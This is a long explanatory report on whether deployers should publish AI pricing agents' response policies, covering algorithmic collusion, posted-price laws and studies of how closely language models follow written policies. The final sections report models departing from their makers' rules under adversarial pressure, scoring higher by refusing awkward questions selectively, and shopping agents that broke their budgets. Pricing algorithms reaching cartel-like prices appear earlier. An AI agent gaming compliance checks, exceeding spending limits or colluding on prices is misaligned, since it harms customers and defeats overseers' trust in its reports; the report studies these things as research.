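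Sellers can also reach high prices without understanding each other. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) models two firms that care only about current profit and never learn each other's strategies. Each uses past prices to estimate whether its competitor reacts to its prices. Sometimes both happen to raise prices at the same time, and each begins to believe that the other is following. Both then raise prices further, which seems to confirm the belief, until they reach roughly the price a cartel would charge. Random changes eventually break the pattern, and prices fall again.

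Keeping pricing rules secret wouldn't stop these episodes, but publishing the rules might help. In the model, the episodes don't occur if each firm is certain that the other doesn't react to its prices. Two firms could give each other that certainty by publishing rules that don't depend on the other's prices.

Secret rules can also interact in ways that neither seller wants. Brown and MacKay recall two Amazon sellers of the same book. The first set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates multiplied the price by about 1.27, until it reached nearly $24 million. Either seller could have predicted this by reading the other's rule.

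### Price-matching guarantees

The economist Steven Salop argued in 1986 that a shop's promise to match any lower price can keep prices high. Customers who want a refund tell the shop about rivals' discounts, which it has already promised to match. Rivals who expect this have less reason to offer discounts. Brown and MacKay compare the effect of the pricing algorithms they study to that of such a promise.

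The promise discourages price cuts less if customers have to claim the lower price. Suppose claiming takes trouble worth 0.50 to each customer in the earlier example. If a rival cuts its price to 9.60, the matching shop's customers can buy from the rival at 9.60 or claim a refund, which brings their total to 10.10 including the trouble. They all go to the rival, which earns 960. Morten Hviid and Greg Shaffer called these "hassle costs" the Achilles' heel of price-matching guarantees in a 1999 paper. An AI agent that matches automatically spares customers the trouble, so its promise may discourage price cuts more than a shop's traditional guarantee.

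Shops can also offer guarantees for innocent reasons. Matching costs a shop little if its prices are already low, so it can use a guarantee to convince customers who don't have time to compare that its prices are good. Juan Máñez studied three British supermarkets in 2006 and concluded that Tesco was using its guarantee this way, rather than to keep prices high.

Ran Zhuo found the opposite effect in a 2017 study of Amazon. Amazon's prices rose by about six percentage points while Target and Best Buy were promising to match them. In laboratory experiments that Brown and MacKay cite, people who used automatic price matching earned more than those who set prices by hand. The effect of a price-matching guarantee seems to depend on whether rivals or customers watch it more closely.

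### The Airline Tariff Publishing case

Airlines in the United States file fares with the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which distributes them to booking systems and other airlines. In December 1992 the US Justice Department sued the company and eight large airlines, alleging that the airlines had used these filings to negotiate over fares. An airline could file an increase that would take effect two weeks later and see whether its competitors filed the same one. If they didn't, it could withdraw the increase before selling any tickets at the new fare.

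In the earlier example, each seller earns 400 if both charge 8. A seller that raises its price to 10 loses all of that until the other follows, but it loses nothing by announcing a future increase that it can cancel. The department also alleged that airlines used codes attached to fares to link different routes. An airline could signal that it would end a discount on a competitor's route if the competitor ended a discount on the airline's route. The airlines defended advance notice as useful to travellers.

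United and USAir settled when the department brought the case, and the other six airlines settled in 1994. The settlements stopped the airlines from announcing most fare increases in advance and restricted their use of end dates and codes. The department estimated that the conduct had cost travellers up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992. Amalia Miller found in 2010 that fares fell during the investigation but rose again after the settlement. Airlines could still raise a fare at the weekend, when they sold few tickets, and withdraw the increase if no other airline matched it.

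Laboratory experiments suggest that announcements matter most when there are few sellers. Hillenbrand and colleagues cite one in which standard, non-binding announcements encouraged collusion when there were two firms but not when there were more. In another, announcements raised prices only temporarily.

A deployer that gives customers notice of a new pricing rule could reduce this risk by giving up the right to withdraw the rule during the notice period. A seller that can't withdraw an announced increase from 8 to 10 will lose its customers if its rival stays at 8, so it can't use the announcement to test the rival's reaction without risking sales. This wouldn't make a matching rule safe, because a matching rule discourages price cuts more when it is binding.

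### Limiting what rivals can learn

A deployer could show its rule to customers but not to rivals. This is practical when the deployer has a few business customers who sign confidentiality agreements. It won't work for a shop with thousands of customers, because a rival can pose as a customer or pay one for a copy.

Disclosure to a regulator is easier to keep confidential. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026), an authority uses disclosure requirements or a test environment to find out what price a pricing program would choose in each market situation. The study tests for signs of collusion in a simulated market where two sellers each choose from three prices. Even this market has 101 equilibria, and real markets have many more prices and sellers. The method also examines a frozen version of the program, so the authority would have to repeat the test whenever the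 program learned something or its deployer changed it.

Even a regulator who knows the whole rule may find nothing to prosecute. The economist Mallesh Pai told Quanta Magazine that without some notion of a threat or an agreement, regulators struggle to object to prices that "feel wrong" (*The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, 2025). Customers who never see the rule can't use it to plan a purchase or to complain.

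Delaying publication disadvantages customers, who would learn the rule only after dealing with the agent. It also does little to prevent collusion if the rule stays the same, because a rival can use last month's price-matching rule to predict how the seller will respond today. For the delay to help, the seller would have to change its rule often enough that rivals couldn't rely on the old one.

Better evidence supports delaying or averaging the price data that algorithms receive. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, simulated two firms whose algorithms learned by trial and error. When the algorithms could see each other's current price, they colluded whether or not they changed prices at the same time. When each saw only the other's average price since its own last change, they colluded only if they usually changed prices together.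 A platform could apply this by giving sellers average prices instead of live ones, provided that sellers couldn't collect the live prices from its website.

However, withholding information can backfire. In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, Wang and Ye (2026) simulated an intermediary that gives pricing algorithms information about the state of demand. Algorithms that weighted future profits heavily earned more when the intermediary disclosed nothing than when it disclosed everything. The study covers information about demand, not pricing rules, but it is a reason to test a restriction before imposing it.

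The remaining option is for a seller to publish what its agent will not do, such as by promising that it won't use any rival's price as an input. If both sellers in the earlier example kept such a promise, a seller that cut its price from 10 to 9 would again earn 900 until the other changed its rule. Brown and MacKay suggest a legal ban on algorithms that respond directly to rivals' prices, or limits on collecting and storing those prices. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) similarly argues that courts could order firms to avoid anticompetitive algorithms without suppressing public price information.

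Courts have been reluctant to give such orders to human sellers. Dorner quotes Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who doubted in a 1988 judgment that a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. Forbidding a program from reading certain data is easier, and an auditor can check the program's inputs.

A promise not to react to a named rival means little if the agent can react to the average of other sellers' prices, because in a market of two sellers that average is the rival's price. The agent could also respond to its own sales. If they suddenly fall from 50 customers to none, it can infer that the rival has cut its price. Brown and MacKay acknowledge that firms might respond to quantities or stock levels instead of prices, but think that rivals' figures are rarely public soon enough to be useful. A seller can see its own sales immediately, however.

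A seller also has little reason to make this promise alone. If it stays at 10 while its rival cuts to 9, it loses every customer until one of them changes its rule. A law or a platform could impose the same restriction on all sellers, but the restriction would also stop their agents from matching a genuine discount.

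## What laws requiring posted prices did to prices

After laws made firms post their prices, prices fell in some markets and rose in others. Such laws go back more than a century, and economists have studied their effects on goods from concrete to groceries. These studies are the nearest long-run evidence on what happens to prices when deployers publish their agents' response policies, because nobody has yet measured that effect.

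A posted price reveals less than a published rule, because it doesn't show how the seller would respond to a rival's price cut. The effects of these laws may therefore understate how much publishing a rule helps rivals. They may also understate the benefit to customers, who could use a rule to plan next week's purchase.

A posted price is more like a rule if the seller must keep it for a time, as when a petrol station has to charge €1.80 until the next morning. The laws also bind every seller in a market, whereas a deployer that publishes its policy voluntarily may be the only one that does.

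### Filed rates and private deals

In the nineteenth century, US railways gave secret rebates to large customers. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to publish their rates, file them with a federal commission and charge only those rates. From 1903, a customer who knowingly accepted a rebate also committed an offence. Courts developed these duties into the filed-rate doctrine, under which the filed rate is the only lawful price, whatever the two sides agreed. In 1915 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a passenger who had been quoted too low a fare by a ticket agent, and the passenger had to pay the railway the difference.

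The doctrine later covered trucks. Between 1981 and 1983, Quinn Freight Lines carried goods for Primary Steel at negotiated rates that it never filed. Quinn went bankrupt, and its estate billed Primary for the difference between those rates and the higher filed ones, about $188,000. The Interstate Commerce Commission thought it unreasonable to collect the money after the two companies had agreed on a lower price. In *Maislin Industries v. Primary Steel* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not excuse Primary from paying. In 1993, Congress passed a law that let many customers settle such claims for a fraction of the amount.

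Filing therefore made a published price strongly binding, but it hurt customers who had relied on a private promise. Suppose a law treated response policies the same way, and a seller's published policy set a firm price of 70. If a buyer's agent negotiated a price of 60 with the seller's agent, the buyer would still owe the other 10, and the seller could break its agent's promise while following its own policy.

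The Supreme Court extended this reasoning to service quality in 1998. A company that resold AT&T's long-distance service tried to hold AT&T to a promise of faster installation and better billing support than the filed tariff provided. The court rejected the claim because a carrier that gives one customer extra service at the filed rate discriminates just as if it had cut that customer's price. This rule protects customers who lack bargaining power, but it also prevents a firm from improving its terms for a customer with unusual needs.

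Rail contracts give some evidence of how secrecy affected rates. In 1980 Congress let railways sign confidential contracts, and in 1986 it required them to disclose more about their grain contracts. Stephen Fuller and colleagues found in 1990 that rates for carrying wheat from the Plains generally rose after the new disclosures.

### Why the FCC stopped taking tariffs

Long-distance telephone companies also had to file their rates with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The requirement made sense when AT&T had a near-monopoly. As competitors grew, the FCC tried to make filing optional for them, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that it lacked the authority. Congress gave it that authority in 1996, and later that year the FCC ordered carriers without market power to stop filing rates for domestic long-distance service. Litigation delayed the order, which took full effect in 2001.

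The FCC argued that competition would keep rates reasonable and that filing tariffs hindered it. A carrier that had to announce a discount gave its rivals an early chance to respond, so it had less reason to offer one. Filing also slowed carriers' responses to changes in cost and demand, made new services more expensive to launch, and made it harder for customers to get terms that suited them. The FCC also worried that having public tariffs in one place would help carriers coordinate their prices without an agreement.

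The FCC's other main reason was the filed-rate doctrine, under which a carrier could sign a long-term contract with a customer, then file a new tariff with worse terms that would override the contract. Without tariffs, ordinary contract and consumer law would apply. The FCC banned filing instead of making it optional because carriers might otherwise file tariffs to escape their contracts or to signal their prices to rivals.

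The FCC changed its mind twice about whether carriers still had to show the public their rates. Its 1996 order required them to keep rate information public. The FCC dropped this requirement in 1997, then restored it in 1999 for services sold to the mass market and required carriers with websites to post the information there. Rivals could read those pages too, but carriers no longer had to give advance notice of a discount, and a posted rate did not override what a carrier had promised a customer.

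A deployer's policy could work in the same way. The law could require the deployer to publish the policy and let customers enforce it, while allowing its agent to offer any customer better terms. Customers would then be protected by the published terms without losing a better deal. Allowing exceptions would make the policy less useful as a commitment to hold firm, and would permit the favouritism that filed tariffs were meant to prevent.

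### When rivals are the main readers

After Prohibition, some US states required alcohol wholesalers to post their prices in advance and hold them for a set period, often a month. Under these "post-and-hold" laws, sellers can read each other's prices before they take effect. In Connecticut, wholesalers have a few days after posting to lower a price to match a competitor's, but they may not undercut it. A wholesaler that posts a low price therefore gains little, because rivals selling the same brand can match it before any shop places an order. Christopher Conlon and Nirupama Rao, who studied the state's spirits market, concluded that this removes wholesalers' incentive to compete on price.

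In 2012, James Cooper and Joshua Wright compared alcohol consumption across states and over time and estimated that these laws reduced it by 2% to 8%, as one would expect if the laws raised prices. They found no measurable drop in drunk-driving accidents or underage drinking. In 2016, however, Henry Saffer and Markus Gehrsitz found no clear effect on consumption. The statistical evidence that the laws discourage price cuts is weaker than the theory, partly because states that keep such laws may differ from the rest in other ways.

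Courts have also disagreed about post-and-hold laws. In 2008, in a case brought by Costco, a federal appeals court struck down Washington State's law for beer and wine because it thought that requiring sellers to hold their posted prices was likely to support collusion. Another appeals court upheld Connecticut's law in 2019, reasoning that wholesalers can each obey the law without agreeing on anything.

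Rivals can raise prices after disclosure even if nobody has to keep to the disclosed prices. Danish concrete producers used to give individual customers secret discounts. In 1993, the competition authority began publishing the prices that each producer actually charged for certain grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. It hoped that better-informed buyers would make the market more competitive.

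Instead, average prices for the published grades rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while general inflation was only 1% or 2%. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard documented the increase in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997). The differences between producers' prices also shrank. The researchers had no comparable market without publication as a control, but they examined rising construction demand and capacity shortages and thought neither could explain such a large change.

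Wet concrete sets quickly, so builders have to choose among a few local plants. Before average prices were published, a producer could give one builder a discount without its rivals finding out. Afterwards, the discount would show up as a lower average in the next report. Builders could see the averages too, but that gave them little leverage if every local producer had stopped giving discounts.

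The Danish prices were records of past sales, and no producer had promised to keep charging them. A deployer that publishes what its agent charged last quarter could have the same effect on rivals without revealing its response policy. Keeping individual deals private would avoid that effect but weaken the commitment.

### When shoppers can compare

Since January 2001, Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme has required the petrol stations it covers to report the next day's price by 2 pm. The government then publishes all the prices, and each station must charge its reported price for 24 hours from 6 am. Drivers can decide in the afternoon whether to fill up today or tomorrow. Unlike Connecticut's wholesalers, a station can't match a rival's price for the coming day, because it learns that price only after reporting its own.

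In 2007 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission estimated that, after the scheme began, petrol prices in Perth, the state capital, fell by about 1.9 Australian cents a litre relative to those in large eastern cities. The estimate allowed for international fuel prices. The economist Don Harding disputed the method and argued that the data did not reliably show a reduction. Supermarket chains also entered petrol retailing during those years, which changed competition, although the commission tried to account for this.

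The early result did not last. *Learning to Coordinate* (David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, 2019) examined 15 years of prices from every petrol station in Perth and found that BP, one of the largest chains, had used its own prices to teach its rivals a pattern over about three years. Stations began raising their prices on the same day each week, then cutting them by similar amounts each day. Competition weakened and retail margins increased. Because everyone could see each station's price, rivals could easily follow BP's experiments.

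Under a one-day hold, a seller has little reason to break such a pattern, because rivals can match a cut the next day. In the earlier two-seller example, a cut from 10 to 9 was unprofitable if the rival matched it within three days.

Chile made petrol stations report their prices to a public website in 2012. The government introduced the duty in different regions at different times, so Fernando Luco could compare stations that already had to report with stations that did not. In *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (2019), he estimated that disclosure raised margins by 9% on average, with smaller increases in areas where consumers searched more for prices. This difference helps to explain the result, because a website can help stations watch their rivals' prices even if few drivers use it. The staggered start makes this stronger evidence than the Danish case.

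By contrast, Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi found that supermarket prices in Israel fell after a posting law took effect. From May 2015, large food chains had to publish online the price of every product in each of their stores, in a form that software could read. Prices in physical stores fell by 4% to 5% relative to several groups that the law did not affect, including prices in the chains' own online shops, which customers could already see. Prices for the same product also varied less from store to store.

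Newspapers and broadcasters used the data to compare the cost of a basket of groceries, and cheap chains advertised the results, so shoppers did not need to study the data themselves. Large chains had been able to monitor one another's shelves before the law, so the public probably learned more from it than rivals did. Chains also sell thousands of products, so it is harder for them to settle on a common price for each than it is for producers of a few grades of concrete.

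The choice of comparison can change the estimated effect, as studies of German petrol prices show. Since 2013, German stations have had to report price changes almost immediately to a central database, and apps show the prices to drivers. Ralf Dewenter and colleagues compared Germany with other European countries and found in 2017 that prices had risen. Felix Montag and colleagues compared German stations with French ones and found that margins had fallen. They also found that margins fell more where local radio broadcast the prices, which is consistent with the Israeli evidence that publicity matters.

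### Germany's noon rule

Germany changed its system again on 1 April 2026, and petrol stations may now raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. Fuel prices had risen sharply after the Iran war began in February, and stations had been changing prices up to 22 times a day on average, according to the Bundesregierung's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. A station that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €100,000. The bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen*, predicted that stronger competition would dampen individual prices and the general price level.

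This law is closer than the others to a published response policy, because everyone can learn from it how prices can change. A driver or rival who sees €1.80 at 3 pm knows that the station will charge no more than that until noon the next day. They can't tell from the rule when the station will cut its price or by how much.

*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) was the first evaluation and came from the research institutes ZEW and DICE. It covers about 15,000 stations from two weeks before the change to two weeks after. The researchers calculated each station's margin by subtracting taxes and wholesale costs from the retail price. They then estimated whether margins jumped on 1 April, allowing for existing trends, weekdays and holidays.

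Margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. The increase reached about 8 cents in the first week, which included Easter, and then settled slightly below 6. Diesel margins rose by an estimated 2 to 3 cents, but they had been so volatile that the researchers could not distinguish this from no change. Small and independent brands raised their petrol margins by about 0.8 cents more than large chains did. Stations in southern Germany raised theirs by about 1.2 cents more than those in the west.

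The rule applied to the whole country at once, so the study cannot compare German stations with and without it. Its estimate depends on the assumption that margins would otherwise have continued on their earlier path, which is a strong assumption a month after a war had disrupted the oil market. In ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation*, Schildknecht notes that petrol prices had been slower than diesel prices to adjust to the war. Some of the increase in petrol margins may therefore have been a delayed adjustment that would have happened without the rule.

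The study also can't separate the noon rule's effect from that of another measure that began the same day. The government made it easier for the Federal Cartel Office, the competition authority, to act against excessive fuel prices, and suspected companies now have to justify their increases. Haucap, one of the study's co-authors, thinks large companies held back because they were more likely to face this scrutiny. If so, margins might have risen further under the noon rule alone. Jung and colleagues call their results preliminary.

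The rule did make prices easier to predict. Before April, they rose and fell seven or eight times a day. They now peak once, just after noon, and are lowest between about 7 am and noon. This helps drivers who can choose when to refuel, but those who have to stop in the early afternoon pay the day's highest prices. The consumer advocate Ramona Pop pointed out that late morning, when petrol is cheapest, is inconvenient for most people with jobs.

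Jung and colleagues measured each hour's change relative to the change at midnight, when margins may also have risen, so their finding of cheaper mornings doesn't necessarily mean that morning drivers pay less than they did before the rule. In *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, Denter (2026) found that Berlin's average petrol price was higher at every hour in the two weeks after the reform than in the two weeks before, although crude oil had become about 1 cent cheaper.

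### Why a ban on increases can raise prices

In Denter's model, a single station sets a price at noon and can lower it, but not raise it, later in the day. Demand is either high or low in each of the two periods. The station knows current demand when it sets its price, but not later demand. If it cuts its price at noon because business is quiet, it cannot raise the price again if demand is high in the evening.

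Suppose fuel costs the station 40 per unit and it sells *d* − *p* units at a price of *p*. Its best price for one period alone is halfway between *d* and 40. Let *d* be 100 when business is busy and 60 when it is quiet, with each equally likely. Without the rule, the station charges 70 when busy and 50 when quiet. With the rule, it starts a quiet noon period at

(*p*ᴸ + γ*p*ᴴ)/(1 + γ)

where *p*ᴸ and *p*ᴴ are its best quiet and busy prices and γ is the chance of a busy period later. This gives about 56.70. The table also shows what happens if *d* falls to 50 in quiet periods.

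| | Quiet demand of 60 | Quiet demand of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best price when quiet | 50 | 45 |
| Best price when busy | 70 | 70 |
| Price at a quiet noon under the rule | 56.70 | 70 |
| Average price without the rule | 60 | 57.50 |
| Average price with the rule | 60 | 63.75 |
| Effect on customers | They gain | They lose |

In the first case, a lower price in the evening, if it is busy, balances a higher one at a quiet noon. Customers gain overall because they buy more in the busy period, when the rule lowers the price. In the second case, the station would rather sell nothing at noon than give up the chance to charge 70 in the evening. The average posted price rises by 6.25, and customers lose the purchases they would have made at 45.

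The example where customers lose is extreme, since few stations would price themselves out of the market for half a day. The model also leaves out competition, which might force a station to cut its price or make it more cautious about cutting. Still, the explanation fits a claim by the ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club. It told reporters in August 2026 that oil companies were adding a risk surcharge because the rule limited when they could raise prices, according to Express' *Wirkt preistreibend*.

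A deployer would face the same problem if it published a policy that its agent will never raise the price it has offered a customer. The policy protects a buyer who takes time to think. But the agent might open at 90 instead of 80, because it could no longer raise an opening price that turned out to be too low.

Austria has had a similar noon rule since 2011. Jung and colleagues note that Austria's public price service shows only the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to compete to be included, whereas German drivers can see every price. The best-known study of the Austrian rule, by Maike Becker and colleagues in 2021, compared Austria with a weighted mix of other countries. Denter reports that it found prices fell, especially for petrol, while Jung and colleagues cite it as part of a literature showing no clear effect on average prices. Haucap and Hans Christian Müller tested the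 Austrian rule in laboratory markets in 2012 and found that it tended to raise prices and profits.

### The rule after its first month

The consumer service Mehr-Tanken examined official price reports from 1 April to 11 May and found that 2,995 of 15,240 German stations, almost one in five, had broken the noon rule by raising prices outside the permitted time. Together they had done so about 17,000 times, according to dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026). The share of stations breaking the rule was highest in Bavaria, at 25.6%, and lowest in Berlin, at 8.2%.

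These figures show that breaches were widespread, but not that they were frequent. Stations that broke the rule did so almost six times each, on average, in 41 days. Even if every breach had happened on a separate day, fewer than 3% of the daily records would have contained one.

Daniel Kaddik, head of the independent stations' association, blamed a badly designed law. He said a price change must pass through tills, payment terminals, price boards and pumps before it reaches the Cartel Office, and that a slow connection or a customer who is still refuelling can delay it. Mehr-Tanken's count left out increases between 11:30 am and 12:30 pm to allow for late and early reports, so delays of a few minutes can't explain the count. Longer technical failures could explain some of it.

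A survey by the same association suggests that many operators lacked the equipment to follow the rule exactly. It covered 132 companies with more than 850 stations, about a quarter of the association's members. Only 45.5% could raise prices at all their stations automatically at exactly noon, and almost two thirds said their systems differed in timing. The companies had an interest in showing that the rule was impractical, and two thirds of them wanted the government to abolish it.

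Enforcement was slow even though the authorities had a nearly complete record of prices. The Cartel Office collects the price reports, but each German state decides whether to impose fines. Schleswig-Holstein was reviewing more than 21,000 possible breaches in August, according to Express. dpa-AFX's *Noch keine Verfahren wegen 12-Uhr-Regel im Norden* (2026) reported that the state had still not opened any formal proceedings by early November. Publishing all of an agent's prices may make breaches easy to count, but someone still has to decide which ones matter and act on them.

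The government's first evaluation, in June, found that stations now changed their prices only six or seven times a day. Prices were steadier but probably no lower, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. In September, Haucap put the number of changes at eight a day, down from 22 before the rule. He added that some stations had changed their opening hours because they could no longer earn such large margins at night.

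By then the rule had lost much of its political support. Schleswig-Holstein asked the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, to consider abolishing it. The ADAC also called for its abolition and reported that diesel prices now varied by 17 cents a litre within a day, more than before the rule. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reported that the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research had judged the rule negatively. Rhein-Zeitung's *Teures Tanken* (2026) reported that in November the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, was preparing a cap on fuel prices from January that would exempt motorway stations.

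The law requires a report on the rule's effects after one year. That report will have more data than Jung and colleagues had, but a simple comparison of pump prices could mislead because the government agreed in April to cut fuel tax by about 17 cents a litre for two months. That cut is nearly three times the estimated effect of the noon rule on petrol margins.

### Why prices rose in some markets and fell in others

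The laws differ in who can make use of the prices, how long sellers must keep them, and how many sellers there are.

| Law | Main readers | How long the price binds | Sellers | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US post-and-hold laws | Rival wholesalers, before prices take effect | Often a month | Few for each brand | 2% to 8% less alcohol sold in one study, no clear effect in another |
| Danish concrete reports | Rival producers and builders | Not at all | A few local plants | Prices up 15% to 20% in a year |
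| Western Australian petrol | Drivers and rivals, the afternoon before | 24 hours | A few large chains | Prices down at first, though this is disputed; margins up later |
| Chilean petrol website | Drivers and rivals | Not at all | A few large chains | Margins up 9% |
| Israeli supermarket prices | Press, shoppers and rivals | Not at all | Large chains with thousands of products | Prices down 4% to 5% |
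| German noon rule | Drivers and rivals | No increase until the next noon | Six companies with 84% of sales | Petrol margins up 5 to 6 cents a litre, diesel unclear |

The effect of posting prices seems to depend mostly on who reads them. Prices fell in Israel, where the press turned raw data into comparisons that shoppers could use, and margins rose less in the parts of Chile where drivers searched more. To benefit, customers must also be able to switch sellers. A Danish builder who learned that a plant 200 kilometres away was cheaper could not use that information. Rivals already have reason to read every price, even without publicity.

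The effect of a price commitment depends on how long it lasts and when rivals can match a cut. Holding a price for a day gives customers time to act on it and, if all sellers must choose at the same time, prevents rivals from matching a cut immediately. Holding it for a month after rivals have had a chance to match it removes most of the reason to cut. The German rule restricts only price increases, which protects a driver who has already seen a low price but makes a station more careful about offering one.

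Having few sellers makes coordination easier, as in the concrete and petrol markets, but it doesn't guarantee higher prices. A few chains also dominate Israeli food retailing, but they sell far more products than petrol stations do, and their cheaper rivals had a strong reason to publicise price comparisons. The six cases also differ in so many other ways, from the product to the quality of the study, that they can't show how much each factor contributed.

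An AI agent's published policy could resemble any of these cases. A firm that sells a standard product against two or three rivals most resembles the Danish concrete producers, especially if its customers can't easily go elsewhere. A retailer with many competitors and thousands of products is closer to the Israeli chains. Buyers' own agents could make more markets resemble the Israeli one by comparing every seller's terms, as newspapers did for Israeli shoppers, and switching to the cheapest. That would lower prices only if some seller still had a reason to undercut the rest.

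## Whether agents act as their published policy says

A published policy is useful to customers, regulators and other agents only if the agent follows it, and fidelity is how closely it does so. Many German petrol stations broke the noon rule, though it was short and simple. A language model that negotiates has to follow a longer text and apply it to messages its writers did not foresee.

### Policies in code and policies in words

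Suppose the seller's policy is a line of code that sets the price at 50 plus half the cost. Whenever the cost is 40, the program charges 70. The price can still be wrong if someone enters a cost of 400 by mistake or runs a different version from the published one. But anyone who has the program and its inputs can run it again and find the error.

Suppose a language model applies the policy "Be friendly, start high, give discounts for fast payment, never sell at a loss." In every negotiation, the model has to decide what counts as fast payment and whether a sale at 45 with free delivery worth 8 is a loss. It may decide the same question differently another time, because its output is partly random. The buyer's messages can also influence the decision, since the model reads them along with the policy. And the deployer or the model's maker can replace the model without changing the policy's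 text.

### Models tested against their makers' own rules

Some AI companies publish long documents on how their models should behave, and researchers have compared the models' behavior with these documents. Models should follow them more closely than they would follow most deployers' policies, because the companies can train their models to do so, while a deployer often just puts its policy in a prompt.

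In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against policy documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test messages for each of 118 statements in these documents, and language models judged whether the replies complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's document, the highest score for any model on its own company's document, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's. The researchers selected messages that would produce a mixture of good and bad replies, so these scores don't measure how often the models break their rules in ordinary conversations.

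Those models are now several generations old. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own results on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of the improvement may come from changes to the Model Spec after OpenAI trained the older models. Anthropic says that its Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high on adherence to Claude's constitution, the company's own document describing how its models should behave.

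OpenAI's prompts were everyday requests, with no attempt to trick the model. A negotiating agent deals with people who profit if it departs from its policy, so it may do worse. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested each rule with four messages, ranging from a direct request to adversarial pressure. GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the strictest rules that applied to it in OpenAI's document, while two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's. OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o is much better partly because its test used different rules, messages and judges.

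The choice of judge can change a compliance score considerably. When Rhodes and Singer had models from three companies judge the same replies, one model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A deployer's claim that its agent follows its policy 90% of the time therefore means little unless the deployer says who judged it and how. The ranking of the models stayed the same across judges, so a comparison of two agents by the same judge is more reliable.

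Rhodes and Singer warn that a model can also raise its score by refusing selectively, because they leave out messages that it declines to answer. A seller's agent that ignored every awkward question about its prices might appear to follow its policy while being useless to the buyer.

### Choosing at stated odds

Some of the policies described earlier depend on chance, such as a one-in-three chance of offering a lower price after a refusal. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether six language models could follow instructions of this kind. The prompt named two letters and told the model to choose one of them with a stated probability. Foster used nine probabilities from 1% to 99% and repeated each prompt many times in separate conversations.

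No model reliably chose letters at the stated odds without help. When the odds were uneven, models that reasoned before answering almost always chose the likelier letter. If a seller's agent did the same, and its published policy made the lower price the less likely offer, it would almost never offer that price. Buyers who refused the first price because of the published odds would rarely get the lower one.

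Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the stated probability of a letter and how often the model chose it. The last column is for a separate game.

| Model | Error without the tool | Error with the tool | Could an opponent clearly profit in the game, even with the tool available? |
|---|---|---|---|
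| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | No |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | Yes |

The remaining errors are about as large as chance alone would produce. Even a perfect randomiser would show an average error of about 2.5 points if Foster tested it as often as the first three models, and about 1.3 points if Foster tested it as often as the others, which had more tests.

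Reasoning and memory were poor substitutes for the tool. Qwen's average error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and twice that when it reasoned first. When models could see their earlier choices, some matched the stated probability too closely to be random. When that probability was one in three, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten choices, whereas random draws would do so in about 12. A buyer who had watched an agent like this make several offers could guess when the next discount would come.

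In the separate game, called matching pennies, the row player wants to match the column player's choice and the column player wants to avoid a match. One of Foster's versions had these prizes, with the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $400, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time and the column player chooses Left a quarter of the time. The column player then averages $150. If the row player always chooses Top, the column player can always choose Right and get $200.

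Raising the $400 prize to $800 doesn't change the row player's equilibrium odds, because those depend only on the column player's prizes. Yet all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time with the larger prize when they reasoned first without the tool. Some worked out the right odds but still chose a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

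The tool helped only when the model used it with sensible odds. Gemma used it in 7% of decisions in the games with unequal odds. Nemotron used it in 94% of them, but its choices as the column player were still far from equilibrium. Foster estimated that an opponent who had studied earlier choices could earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. These models could carry out stated odds with the tool, but often chose a poor strategy on their own.

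A deployer whose policy depends on chance should therefore set the odds itself and have a separate program make the draw. The program could then give the model only the result, such as "offer 60 now", so the model wouldn't have to decide whether to use a tool.

### Shopping agents that broke their budgets

A spending limit is one of the simplest rules a policy can contain. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave buyers' agents a budget and told them to reject any price above it. The agents negotiated prices for 50 real products (electronics, vehicles and homes). Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost, and it was told not to sell below that.

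Nine models played both roles against one another and against copies of themselves. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no price could satisfy both sides, so the agents should have ended the talks without a deal.

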